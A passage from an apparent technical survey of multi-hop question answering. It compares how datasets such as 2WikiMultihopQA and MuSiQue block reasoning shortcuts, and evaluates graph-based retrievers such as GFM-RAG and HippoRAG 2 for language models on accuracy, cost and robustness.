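These rules keep the whole chain out of any single article, but a reader can still guess the answer from the second article alone. A single-hop model averaged an F1 of 86.7 on the full set. Ho and colleagues put the questions it solved, about 80% of the total, into the training data and drew the development and test sets from the rest. A single-hop BERT then scored 55.9, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. The filter made the test harder but left the training set full of questions that a model can solve in a single hop.

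The method also creates some faulty questions. For example, an article about Rakel Dink mentions "Hrant Dink" only as part of a foundation's name, so it doesn't support the Wikidata fact that he was her husband. The researchers found a mismatch between the text and the Wikidata fact in 8 of 100 examples.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined single-hop questions into 24,814 questions with two to four hops. They wanted answering every step to work better than skipping to the last one. If a model answers each step correctly with probability $p$ when it has the previous answer, it gets all $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$. If it can answer the last step without the previous answer with probability $r$, working through every step is the better strategy only when $r<p^k$. With $p=0.8$ and three hops, $p^k$ is 0.51, so a shortcut that works 60% of the time is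 better.

To keep $r$ low, they hid the previous answer in each later question, asked trained models to answer it anyway, and discarded the question if the models did too well. This filter would remove a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, because the text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel. Only 26.5% of the candidate later questions passed. They also kept single-hop questions and their answers from appearing in both the training and test data, and drew irrelevant paragraphs from those that support other questions.

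The next table compares answer F1 on the three datasets, with 20,000 training questions for each:

| Reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning, trained for the probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue is harder to solve from one paragraph. Without its filter on later questions, the single-paragraph score rises from 32.0 to 59.2. On 2WikiMultihopQA, by contrast, a model can score 50.1 without seeing the question.

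But much of the fall occurs because MuSiQue is harder for every model. Under normal conditions, the reader used for the disconnected scores gets 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Its disconnected score is about 80% of its normal score on both. The normal and disconnected scores come from separately trained versions of the reader, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but there is little sign in it that the reader relies less on disconnected reasoning on MuSiQue.

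A second version, MuSiQue-Full, is harder to answer without connecting the facts. It also pairs each question with a text that lacks the answer to one of its steps, and a model must identify which text is sufficient. On the test set, the single-paragraph reader's score falls from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop reader's score falls from 52.3 to 34.8.

### An audit with 2026 language models

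Current language models can often answer these questions after losing a fact they are supposed to need. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took the questions that each model answered correctly with the full text, removed the evidence for one hop at a time and counted how often the answer became wrong. They call this share the behavioral necessity rate. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent:

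| Dataset | Necessity rate | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, irrelevant text removed | Accuracy, one hop's evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA with plausible false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

(The last row uses the questions by Bhuiya and colleagues from an earlier section.)

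Keyword shortcuts can't fully explain rates this low. If a model ignored the first hop of every two-hop question and took the answer from the second paragraph, removing that paragraph should still make it fail, so the rate would be about 50%. A rate of 17% means the models must often be answering without the passage meant to contain the answer. Memory is the most likely reason, though on HotpotQA only the supporting sentences were removed, and other sentences may have repeated the fact.

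*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) tried to separate memory from guessing by first asking language models the first-hop question without any text. When a model didn't know the missing fact, removing the first document lowered accuracy on two-hop questions. The drop was smaller on questions with three or four hops, and fine-tuned models improved on those with four. Memory of the first fact can't explain the correct answers these models still gave without the document, so they must involve some guessing or matching of later facts.

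Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to block both routes. They replaced the entities with invented ones so that models couldn't recall the answer, and added complete but false paths that led to other answers. For example, if the question is about a manuscript by a man's son, the text might also describe one by his nephew in a different museum. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%.

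On a sample of 73 questions, inventing the entities and rewriting the evidence raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false paths raised it to 91.3%. The two changes contributed about equally. The first kept models from answering from memory, but it also split some facts into several pieces that a model had to combine.

Tao and colleagues note that the high rate doesn't reveal what happens inside the models. When a true fact is missing, a complete false path may be the best option left. Still, with the full text, the three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, so they can often combine the facts when easier ways to answer are removed.

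## Graph networks as retrievers for large language models

Language models can often combine two facts once they have both, so much of the remaining difficulty is finding the passage with the second fact. Most recent graph systems for multi-hop questions therefore use the graph to choose passages and leave the reading to a language model. *HippoRAG* (2024) contrasts its approach, which uses a graph only to improve the search, with earlier systems that used a graph network to help a model reason over text the search had already found.

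Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages and has a language model answer from them. Its basic form uses dense retrieval, in which an encoder turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the passages closest to the question go to the language model. Like a single keyword search, this can miss the passage for the second hop. *SHREK* (2026) explains that a graph over the whole collection can lead to that passage from an earlier one. CogQA followed links this way in 2019, but it had to run BERT on each article it visited. The newer systems extract the links before any question arrives.

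### How GFM-RAG ranks passages

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GFM-RAG*, trained a graph network with 8 million parameters to choose passages. One of their examples asks which football club the singer of "Grow Some Funk of Your Own" owned. The system works in five steps, the first two of which it completes in advance:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the names in each passage and writes triples, such as ("Grow Some Funk of Your Own", is a song by, Elton John).
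2. The names become nodes and the triples become edges. An encoder compares the names and adds an "equivalent" edge between any two that are similar enough, such as Elton John and Sir Elton Hercules John.
3. Each entity named in the question starts with the question's vector. All other nodes start at zero.
4. Six rounds of message passing spread this information through the graph, and an output layer gives every entity a relevance score between 0 and 1.
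5. The 20 highest-scoring entities determine the ranking of the passages.

KGNN had edges for five Wikidata relations. GFM-RAG accepts any phrase as a relation, and its graph for 9,221 HotpotQA passages has 45,112 of them. The phrase affects the message that travels along the edge:

$$h_i'=\text{Update}\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{(j,r)}h_j*g(h_r)\Big)$$

The sum covers each neighbour $j$ and the relation $r$ connecting it to node $i$. The vector $h_r$ comes from the same encoder as the question's vector, and $g$ is a small learned network. A neighbour whose vector is zero adds nothing to the sum, so information about the question spreads outwards one edge per round.

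In the last step, each of the 20 entities adds $1/n$ to the score of every passage that mentions it, where $n$ is the number of passages that do. Suppose Elton John appears in four passages and Watford Football Club in two. A passage that mentions both, and none of the other 18, scores 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. The relevance scores determine which entities are used, but not how much each one adds. Without the extra weight for rare names, recall@5 on HotpotQA (the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five) falls from 87.1 to 78.6.

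Luo and colleagues also traced the paths that most influenced the result. For the football question, the strongest path runs from the song to Elton John, then to Sir Elton Hercules John and on to Watford. Its last edge comes from a triple about the club naming a stand after him. This path has more influence than the one through "owned" (1.095 against 0.915). This does not harm retrieval, because both paths lead to the right club, but it makes the top path a poor explanation of the answer, as it was in DFGN.

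The network first learns to predict the missing entity in a triple. It then trains on 60,000 questions from the training sets of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, with the entities in the supporting passages as targets.

### HippoRAG spreads scores without training

HippoRAG builds a similar graph but uses a fixed rule, Personalized PageRank, to spread scores over it. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) gives the rule as:

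$$v^{(k+1)}=(1-d)\,e_s+d\,v^{(k)}T$$

Here $v^{(k)}$ holds each node's score after $k$ steps, $e_s$ holds the starting scores, and the matrix $T$ divides a node's score among its neighbours. At each step, a share $d$ of each node's score moves along the edges and the rest returns to the starting nodes.

Suppose a question asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. Hort's node starts with a score of 1, $d$ is 0.5, and the node has two equally weighted edges, one to Montebello, where he was born, and one to a football club, which is made up for this example. After one step, Hort has 0.5, and Montebello and the club have 0.25 each. The rule treats both edges alike, even though the question is about a birthplace. GFM-RAG can learn to treat them differently because their relation vectors differ. *Breaking the Static Graph* proposes edge weights that depend on the question, and *SelfGraphRAG*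 (2026) replaces PageRank with a learned scoring function.

*From RAG to Memory* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which keeps PageRank but changes where it starts. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the triples and has a language model discard irrelevant ones. It also adds a node for each passage, with a small starting score based on similarity to the question. For the question about Hort, dense retrieval with the NV-Embed-v2 encoder found his article but not Montebello's among its top three, while HippoRAG 2 found both.

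### Retrieval and answer scores

Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the top five passages from each retriever. ColBERTv2 is the dense retriever. Each cell shows recall@5 and then answer F1:

| Retriever | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 42.8 | – / 24.1 | – / 39.0 |
| ColBERTv2 | 79.3 / 57.7 | 49.2 / 26.4 | 68.2 / 43.3 |
| HippoRAG | 77.7 / 55.0 | 51.9 / 29.8 | 89.1 / 59.5 |
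| GFM-RAG | 87.1 / 66.9 | 58.2 / 40.4 | 95.6 / 77.7 |

GFM-RAG raises answer F1 over dense retrieval by 9 points on HotpotQA, 14 on MuSiQue and 34 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Not all of this comes from the graph, since GFM-RAG trained on questions from all three datasets. A better control is GFM-RAG's own sentence encoder, fine-tuned on multi-hop questions and used without the graph. The next table compares recall@5 and adds results from Gutiérrez and colleagues:

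| Retriever | Graph | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFM-RAG's encoder, original | No | 73.3 | 46.3 | 59.4 |
| GFM-RAG's encoder, fine-tuned | No | 82.3 | 55.0 | 76.7 |
| GFM-RAG | Yes | 87.1 | 58.2 | 95.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | No | 94.5 | 69.7 | 76.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Yes | 96.3 | 74.7 | 90.4 |

The graph network beats the fine-tuned encoder by 4.8 points on HotpotQA, 3.2 on MuSiQue and 18.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. If only the top two passages count, the leads grow to 11.3, 7.4 and 25.7 points. The lead is probably largest on 2WikiMultihopQA because Ho and colleagues generated that dataset from Wikidata triples, so its questions follow the kind of edges that these graphs contain. A version of GFM-RAG trained only on HotpotQA still reached 92.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so training on the same dataset doesn't explain the lead.

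NV-Embed-v2, which has 7 billion parameters and uses no graph, beats GFM-RAG by 7 points on HotpotQA and 11.5 on MuSiQue. The two papers' 1,000-question samples appear to be the same, and simple retrievers score about the same in both papers, so the comparison is reasonable. GFM-RAG is at a disadvantage because it compares the question only with names and relations, never with the text of a passage. Using NV-Embed-v2 as GFM-RAG's encoder made almost no difference.

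HippoRAG 2 adds a graph to NV-Embed-v2 and improves its recall on all three datasets. With Llama-3.3-70B as the reader, the graph raises answer F1 from 61.5 to 71.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 45.7 to 48.6 on MuSiQue, but only from 75.3 to 75.5 on HotpotQA. A strong encoder evidently finds most of HotpotQA's second passages from the question alone, as the paragraph selectors of DFGN and HGN did.

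HippoRAG 2's retrieval also depends on how it links the question to the graph. When it started only from names in the question, its average recall fell from 87.1 to 74.6, below the 80.2 that NV-Embed-v2 averages without a graph.

The best evidence that GFM-RAG's edges matter comes from varying the number of rounds. Going from one round to two raised recall@5 from 74.2 to 85.4 on HotpotQA and from 75.7 to 93.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Further rounds added at most about three points. Each round also adds about a million parameters, but the later rounds add as many for little gain, so the second round more likely helps because it lets information travel two edges instead of one. A second round did little for the graph readers of 2019, whose input already contained the relevant text.

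Successors bring text back into the graph. *G-reasoner* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has 34 million parameters, adds nodes for documents and gives every node a vector based on its text. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) selects a small part of the graph for each question. *UniGFM-RAG* (2026) combines the graph network and the language model in one system.

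### The cost of building the graph

Extracting triples for GFM-RAG takes about 48 million tokens and costs $2.93 per 10,000 passages with GPT-4o-mini. At that price, processing the five million opening paragraphs in HotpotQA's fullwiki setting would cost about $1,500. GFM-RAG takes 0.11 seconds per HotpotQA search, compared with 0.04 for ColBERTv2 and 3.2 for a version of HippoRAG that alternates between searching and reasoning with a language model.

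Other graphs can take far more time and tokens than plain retrieval. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) measured 135 seconds to prepare one collection for dense retrieval and between 5,560 and 7,702 seconds to build graphs for it. On LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, HippoRAG 2 used 221 million tokens in total and plain retrieval used 33 million. HippoRAG 2 was more accurate than plain retrieval on questions about several documents (40.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate on questions about one (33.8% against 37.5%).

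### Which questions benefit

Han and colleagues compared the methods with the same passage length, encoder and reader (Llama-3.1-8B). Besides HippoRAG 2, they tested Microsoft's GraphRAG, which groups related entities and summarises each group, and RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries without an entity graph. The first two rows give F1 and the others accuracy on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that need several documents:

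| Questions | Plain retrieval | RAPTOR | GraphRAG, local search | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single-hop) | 64.8 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, inference | 92.2 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 91.5 |
| MultiHop-RAG, comparison | 57.6 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| MultiHop-RAG, temporal | 30.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| MultiHop-RAG, no answer in the text | 96.0 | 90.0 | 80.1 | 85.7 |
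| MultiHop-RAG, all | 67.0 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

The graphs help most with temporal questions, though RAPTOR achieves about three quarters of that gain without an entity graph. Gathering information from several places may therefore matter more than edges between entities. Plain retrieval does better than the graphs on single-hop questions and is much better at identifying unanswerable questions.

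GraphRAG's local search gained only two points overall on MultiHop-RAG, but it changed the result on about a quarter of the questions. The reader answered 13.6% correctly only with the graph and 11.6% only without it. Giving the reader passages from both methods often worked better than using either alone, but this requires running both.

These results depend a lot on the set-up. On Natural Questions, Gutiérrez and colleagues found HippoRAG 2 slightly ahead of dense retrieval (63.3 against 61.9), while Han and colleagues found it almost four points behind. On HotpotQA, Han and colleagues measured a gain of three points, compared with 0.2 for Gutiérrez and colleagues. The two teams used different encoders and readers, and a graph can add more when the encoder is older.

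Some tests can hardly detect a difference between graph-based and plain retrieval. In *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025), Llama-3-70B answered 57.3% of one set of multi-hop questions correctly with HippoRAG and 56.8% with plain retrieval. It answered 55.9% correctly with no retrieved text, so these questions are a weak test of retrieval.

In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that HotpotQA and similar datasets mostly test whether a system can find separate facts. They contrast asking where a company's founder was born with asking why the company failed in a particular market. Their own benchmark includes summaries and creative writing, for which they expect a graph of causes and events to be more useful. Such answers are harder to grade. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two summaries, swapping their order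 sometimes reversed its preference. The order also affected GPT-5.4, but less.

### Missing edges and misleading text

Graph retrieval can also fail because the extractor missed a fact, which leaves the graph without an edge for it. In one graph that Han and colleagues built from HotpotQA, only 65.8% of the answer entities appeared. A reader given only triples from that graph scored an F1 of 25.0, compared with 42.6 when it also received the source text and 60.0 with plain retrieval.

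Luo and colleagues tested a weaker extractor by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5. GFM-RAG's recall@5 fell by 2.4 points on HotpotQA, 2.4 on MuSiQue and 5.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, while HippoRAG's fell by 1.6, 1.7 and 0.4. They concluded that GFM-RAG is more robust to the quality of the graph, but by these figures it is less robust, because its recall fell more than HippoRAG's on all three datasets. GFM-RAG was still more accurate than HippoRAG on each of them.

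*A2RAG* (2026) describes a harsher test, which deleted nodes and their edges at random but left the text unchanged. Retrieval from the graph alone got much worse. A2RAG, which uses the graph to locate the original passages, still outperformed both graph-only and text-only retrieval. A damaged graph can therefore still be useful if the reader model receives the text. Random deletion is a mild test in one respect, because it often misses the single edge that joins two hops. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) identifies such missing bridge edges as a source of failure, along with lost qualifiers such as times and places.

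Luo and colleagues did not test GFM-RAG against false text, which is closer to the attacks on DFGN. An extractor would probably turn the planted sentence about an island southwest of Hawaii's capital into a triple. GFM-RAG's edges carry the relation, unlike DFGN's, so the network could in principle reject the false island by distinguishing "southwest of" from "northwest of". *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) sets up a relevant test by building its graph from both helpful and misleading documents, so false statements get edges too.

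Results on unanswerable questions provide some evidence that graph retrieval is fragile. Han and colleagues improved GraphRAG's graph by extracting it with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-70B as the reader, this raised overall accuracy on MultiHop-RAG from 71.2% to 75.1% but lowered accuracy on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%. Plain retrieval scored 91.4% on those questions. A richer graph may give the reader more related material from which to construct an answer that the text doesn't support.
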